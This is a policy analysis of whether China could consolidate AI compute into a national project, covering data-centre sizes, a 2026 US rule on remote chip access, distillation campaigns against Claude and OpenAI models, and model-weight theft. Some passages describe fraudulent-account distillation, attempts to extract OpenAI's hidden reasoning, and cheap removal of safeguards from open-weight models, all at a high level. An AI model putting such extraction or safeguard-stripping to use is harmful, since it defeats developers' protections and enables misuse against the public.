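The large Chinese data centres that outsiders have studied are much smaller than AI 2027's Centralized Development Zone and have different owners. The table uses Epoch AI's pages on three of them, *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, *Huawei Horinger* and *Alibaba Zhangbei*, and its figures for Colossus 2, the American site with the most computing power.

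| Site | Owner of the chips | H100 equivalents | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNET, Ulanqab | Possibly ByteDance | 123,000 | 221 MW |
| Huawei, Horinger | Huawei | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei | Alibaba | 32,000 | 169 MW |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| AI 2027's zone, February 2027 | DeepCent and the state | 2,000,000 | Not given |

The three Chinese sites together have 12% of the computing power that AI 2027 gives the zone. Epoch AI's estimates would have to be far too low for the sites to match it. About 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, so VNET's campus probably has between 160 and 310 megawatts.

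Larger sites are planned. Epoch AI projects that VNET's campus will reach 388,000 H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2027. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* cites a Bloomberg report of a one-gigawatt DeepSeek site, also in Ulanqab, that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips there, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026), though the company hasn't confirmed the project.

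Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with cheap wind power, is the closest thing to the zone in AI 2027. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) calls it China's largest base for AI computing. But Alibaba's cloud business runs nearly half of the data centres there, and Huawei, DeepSeek and Apple have built others. Ulanqab is an industrial cluster where many companies rent land and buy electricity, and Apple's presence makes it an unlikely site for a secret national project.

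An earlier plan was more concentrated. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes a group of projects that would put 80,500 of the chips, or 70%, at a single site. That site would still have only about 4% of the zone's computing power, and its builders couldn't legally import the chips.

### National networks and chip purchases

The Chinese state has two large programmes for computing power. "Eastern Data, Western Compute", which began in 2021, encourages companies to build data centres in regions with cheap electricity, and includes Alibaba's Zhangbei site. The National Integrated Computing Network is meant to pool capacity across public and private data centres, according to RAND. China had 633 large data centres in 2023, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025).

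Neither programme is close to being a single project, because the companies keep their machines, researchers and models. A good network could still make a later merger easier, since in AI 2027 the companies divide tasks between their data centres before most of the chips are in the zone. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a vendor's blog post, claims that a network opened in December 2025 links 40 cities and achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. That would be remarkable for training large models, but it needs independent confirmation.

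Beijing also seems to influence which chips companies buy. Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* reports that President Trump said in 2026 that Beijing had refused to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 because "they want to develop their own". The Decoder reports that Chinese chipmakers had 41% of the domestic market for AI chips. A ban on foreign chips protects Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, but it doesn't assign chips to a national laboratory. In the short run, it leaves every Chinese developer with fewer good chips.

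### Rented chips and the American rule

*BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman, explains that American export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. The US Commerce Department restricted these rentals with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a Chinese company access to more computing power than about 750 H100 chips provide.

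The rule covers some obvious workarounds. Linked data centres count as one, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so a provider can't avoid the rule by splitting a large order among connected sites. A provider also needs a licence to train a model for a Chinese company, even if it doesn't rent the company the chips (Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026)).

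A company could still do useful experiments on 750 chips, but it couldn't train a flagship quickly. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and developers might achieve 40% of that in practice. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about the size of China's largest so far, would take

2 × 10²⁵ / (750 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 67 million seconds,

or a little over two years.

The Commerce Department will consider each licence application separately, so the rule isn't a complete ban. Some operators that were already renting out more than the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to the American broadcaster VOA. Most of the rule's effects were therefore still to come in early December.

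*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites anonymous sources who said two companies already expected delays. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It fell behind partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. The new rule came too late to explain much of that delay, but it could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

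Moonshot is more exposed because it prefers to rent chips abroad. It has released a major model about every six months, which would put Kimi K4 in January 2027. One source thought K4 could slip to mid-2027, and that the gap between models could grow to a year or more if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing power. Moonshot had reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and was looking for capacity in Europe. But the rule applies in Europe too, so it would need a provider with a licence for any large amount.

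The effects will differ between companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Alibaba also relies heavily on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips.

### Would scarcity lead to a merger?

A chip shortage gives the state a reason to decide who gets chips. According to Moonshot's sources, the capacity available in China couldn't replace what the company rents abroad, so Moonshot might have to ask the state or a competitor for help. Huawei can't quickly fill the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall relative to Nvidia's, from less than 4% in 2026 to perhaps 1% by 2028, if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. If most developers came to depend on Huawei, officials could direct the supply through one company, which is much easier than controlling hundreds of rental contracts abroad.

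But scarcity can also keep companies apart. They have coped with it in different ways. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable. A company that wants an American licence also has good reason to stay visibly independent of the state. A merged national project would be unlikely to get a licence, so China could lose some of the chips that the merger was meant to pool. Officials may also allocate the remaining chips poorly, since RAND describes the state's existing distribution of chips to companies as inefficient.

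In the winter of 2026–27 the reasons to stay separate seem stronger, because existing rentals can continue for a while and private investors are still willing to pay for chips. This could change later in 2027 if Washington refuses most licences and Huawei's systems prove unreliable in long training runs. The state could then ration chips, for example by promising most of Huawei's production to two or three companies, which would concentrate computing power but leave the laboratories separate.

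### How visible a secret project would be

A site as large as AI 2027's zone would be very hard to hide. VNET's campus, which probably uses Huawei chips, needs about 1.8 kilowatts for each H100 equivalent. At that rate, the 2 million H100 equivalents due in the zone in early 2027 would need 3.6 gigawatts, almost three times as much as Colossus 2. They would also need enormous cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. Epoch AI relied partly on moving cooling-tower fans and parked cars to judge that buildings at Huawei's Horinger site were in use. Buildings there take about two years to go from an empty shell to full operation, so the zone should have been visibly under construction long before December 2026.

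Epoch AI could still miss a site that nobody had mentioned, because it finds most sites through announcements, news reports and similar sources before it studies satellite images. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the available data on Chinese computing power as lower bounds because so much of it is hidden. Satellite images also don't show who is using the chips inside a building.

A project spread over existing data centres would therefore be much harder to detect. Outsiders might notice researchers who stopped publishing or companies that released fewer models than their chips should allow. These clues are ambiguous. For example, the delay to GLM-5.5 could also be explained by the state taking some of Z.ai's chips, although the reported causes are more likely. Publicly traded companies would have more trouble hiding a large loss of chips or staff because they have to publish accounts.

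In the first stage of the merger in AI 2027, the companies share only ideas. This requires no new buildings and everyone stays in their old jobs, so it could have begun by December 2026 without outsiders noticing.

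## Theft of weights and copying through distillation

A theft of weights would be even harder for outsiders to notice than a secret merger, because the victim would still have its copy and might not disclose the theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. The main American accusations against Chinese AI companies in 2026 were about distillation, although officials and headlines often called it stealing. For example, Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) is about companies that queried American models and kept the answers.

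### What each kind of copying provides

| | What the taker gets | What it still needs | Need for further access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | A complete working model | Chips and software to run it | None |
| Theft of trade secrets | Designs, code or research results | Engineers, chips and time to use them | None |
| Distillation | Answers from the model, and so part of its behaviour | A model of its own to train | Needed for each new set of answers |

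Someone who steals weights can run the model almost at once and keep using it after the victim improves its security. The US government once required licences for sending model weights abroad. According to Wccftech's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, one of its reasons was that stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously". But a stolen model doesn't improve by itself, and stealing it doesn't automatically teach the thief how to build the next one.

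Trade secrets can save a laboratory months of failed experiments, but its engineers still have to build something from them, and a method designed for one company's chips may not suit another's.

A company that distills an American model has to collect new answers when a stronger one comes out, and the American developer can try to block the company's access.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to competitors distilling its models without permission through fraudulent accounts.

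### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer, but the reported material did not include model weights. While still at Google, Ding became involved with one Chinese technology company and founded another, Zhisuan, which planned to adapt Google's computing platform for China, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

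In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On 20 August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (The Standard, *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). The theft convictions stood because that crime requires no link to a foreign state. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, although each theft count carried up to ten years.

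In the scenarios, Chinese intelligence agencies organize the theft, whereas Ding looks more like an entrepreneur who wanted a head start. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that he had applied to a Chinese government talent programme, but that the judge saw no indication at trial that any of his colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

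The material he took could still be useful to a state that had stolen a model. In both AI 2027 and CFG's arms race scenario, China has trouble running stolen weights on its own hardware, and knowing how Google coordinates thousands of chips might help with that.

The case also shows how long a theft can stay out of public view. Prosecutors indicted Ding in March 2024, 22 months after the first upload. If a theft of weights in early 2026 took as long to come to light, the public would not hear about it until around the end of 2027. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore weak evidence that no weights were stolen in the past two years.

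### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic first accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation in February 2026. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described later campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gave figures for five of them, including the electronics company Xiaomi. The last column of the table divides each total by the length of the period.

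| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The total is about 190 million. DeepSeek made more than three times as many requests per day as Moonshot, but its share looks small because it covers only two weeks.

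These figures measure how heavily the companies used Claude, not how much their own models learned from it. Z.ai, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. They saved some of these answers for training, but it isn't clear how many.

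Alibaba also used Claude to develop its training infrastructure and to help with research on model architecture. This helped Alibaba's researchers directly, so it wasn't distillation. It is closer to the faster AI research that China wants from Agent-2 in AI 2027. Chinese companies were already getting some of that help from commercially available models, without stealing weights.

The forwarded requests make it less likely that the Chinese government directed the campaign. Anthropic says that one user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance data on a single person in Chengdu to what he thought was Moonshot's Kimi model. The data came from hundreds of cameras, some outside military facilities, and Moonshot sent it to an American company. A government in charge of the campaign is unlikely to have allowed this. Moonshot seems more likely to have acted in its own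 interest without thinking much about the state's.

### What American officials claim

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI jointly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. That is a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered the extraction.

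The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique (eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*).

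The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party went further in a joint report on 20 November. They concluded that much of China's "apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models" and that American firms were helping to supply training data.

The committees had investigated for seven months. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. These companies could explain why Americans use Chinese models but would know much less about how Chinese laboratories train them. For information on training, the committees could draw on the September warning, classified briefings and talks with leading AI developers, some of which had made the accusations themselves. The public part of the report therefore doesn't really confirm the accusations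 independently. The report also has a classified annex, so officials may have evidence that outsiders can't assess.

### Moonshot's denial

In July 2026 the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful generally available model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Moonshot denied that distillation explained the performance of its Kimi K3 model and told a Chinese newspaper that the gains came from original changes to the architecture.

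Anthropic's September account only partly supports Kratsios. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of distillation, but says the great majority of the customer requests Moonshot forwarded in one ten-day period went to the less powerful Opus models. The only attempt to distill Fable that Anthropic describes was by Z.ai, which gave up and switched to other models. Kratsios may have had other information.

OpenAI made a separate accusation on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes attempts to extract the hidden reasoning its models produce while working on a task. A competitor could learn more from this reasoning than from the final answers, because it shows how the model reached them. OpenAI says the operators didn't break its encryption or get into a database, so this was misuse of a service rather than a break-in.

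According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI counted 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users, mostly on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI didn't disclose how many requests succeeded or how many of the users had links to Moonshot. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the company offered no hard evidence for blaming people associated with Moonshot.

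Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, more than a week before the busiest days of the campaign, so most of these requests came too late to explain how well K3 did at launch. Some of the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic reports from May to July would also have come too late. But Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of distillation in February, which would have left plenty of time to use any material collected by then in K3.

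Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse and would benefit if customers or governments came to distrust Chinese models. They also hold the server logs, so others cannot easily check their claims. Moonshot has as much reason to deny those claims. Outside researchers have noticed suggestive signs in some open-weight models, but one researcher, Joachim Schaeffer, told The Stack that "there's no proof".

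### How much distillation contributes

There doesn't seem to be an independent estimate of how much Chinese progress comes from distillation. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant improvements with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. That is plausible, but Anthropic has an interest in the question, and its experiments don't show how much distillation improved any particular Chinese model.

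In comments to VOA, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, distinguished between pretraining, which gives a model its basic abilities and takes enormous computing power, and post-training, which improves how the model does particular tasks. Answers from another model are most useful in post-training. Better defences against distillation should therefore slow the updates between major releases first, while a shortage of chips should do more damage to the next flagship model.

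A rough calculation supports this. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens from Claude, the total would be about 300 billion tokens, less than 1% of a pretraining run of 35 trillion tokens. The 2,000-token figure is a guess, but distilled answers clearly can't replace most of the text that a large model needs for pretraining. They can matter far more in post-training, where developers use much less data and its quality is more important.

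Reuters' anonymous sources partly blamed better American defences for slower progress at Z.ai and Moonshot. One said Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to distil, according to The Business Times. This is some indirect evidence that distillation mattered to Moonshot, which would otherwise have had little reason to look for substitutes. Moonshot's explanation for K3 could still be largely true, because a better architecture helps in pretraining and distilled answers help later in training.

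How much distillation contributed to GLM-5.3 is less clear. Z.ai credits the model's hacking gains to post-training, and Anthropic says that Z.ai had another American company's top model solve hacking problems before the release, so distillation could explain part of the improvement. But the House committees cite an American developer's finding that Z.ai's model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's restricted model Mythos Preview. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5. If both claims are right, Z.ai came close to Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks without copying from it, although in Z.ai's own tests GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos 5.

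### If the leaders keep their best models private

Chinese companies couldn't distill a model like Agent-2 in AI 2027, because OpenBrain uses it only internally. Distillation also becomes less useful when a company delays releasing its models. Suppose the American leader uses each new model internally for four months before selling access, and a Chinese company needs another three months to collect answers and train on them. The Chinese company is then copying a model that the leader had seven months earlier. If AI has made the leader's research ten times faster, the leader makes almost six years of ordinary progress in those seven months.

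This gives China a stronger reason to steal weights as a takeoff approaches. Better defences against distillation could have a similar effect earlier, while the models are still on sale. With stolen weights, China could also query a model without limit and train other models on its answers, as it does in CFG's arms race scenario. Theft would therefore let China resume distillation after the leader had cut it off.

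Failed distillation wouldn't necessarily lead to theft. Companies seem to have run the 2026 distillation campaigns for their own benefit, whereas in the scenarios the state decides to steal. Losing access to Claude could hurt Moonshot badly without convincing Chinese leaders to risk American retaliation by stealing weights. They could give Moonshot more chips instead.

All the American companies would also have to withhold their best models. Moonshot's reported switch to Google and Meta suggests that one good model on the market may be enough to keep distillation going. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, OpenBrain has two competitors only a month behind. If either sold access to its newest model, Chinese companies could learn from a system almost as good as OpenBrain's without stealing anything.

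Mythos Preview is an early example of a leading model that outsiders can't easily distill. Chinese agencies have had a reason to steal it since April 2026. No theft has become public, but that is weak evidence that they haven't tried.

### When a distilled model has open weights

If a Chinese company distills Claude and publishes the resulting weights, anyone, including people Anthropic refuses to serve, can download a model with some of Claude's abilities. Anthropic says its safeguards don't carry over to a distilled model. The Chinese company can add its own, but the House committees estimate that users could remove the safeguards from Z.ai's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power.

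The committees also describe breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is evidence that criminals can use open Chinese models, but it doesn't show that the model's hacking ability came from distillation.

Other developers can train on a published model's answers without getting past Anthropic's defences, so one successful distillation campaign could help every Chinese lab. This gives American companies another reason to keep their best models private, because selling access could help a competitor produce a free alternative.

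Stolen weights, unlike distillation, would probably make Chinese laboratories less open. If a laboratory published a model built from stolen weights, foreign researchers might find traces of the original, and the victim would then learn of the theft. A Chinese company that had published its distilled models might therefore have to keep a stolen one secret.
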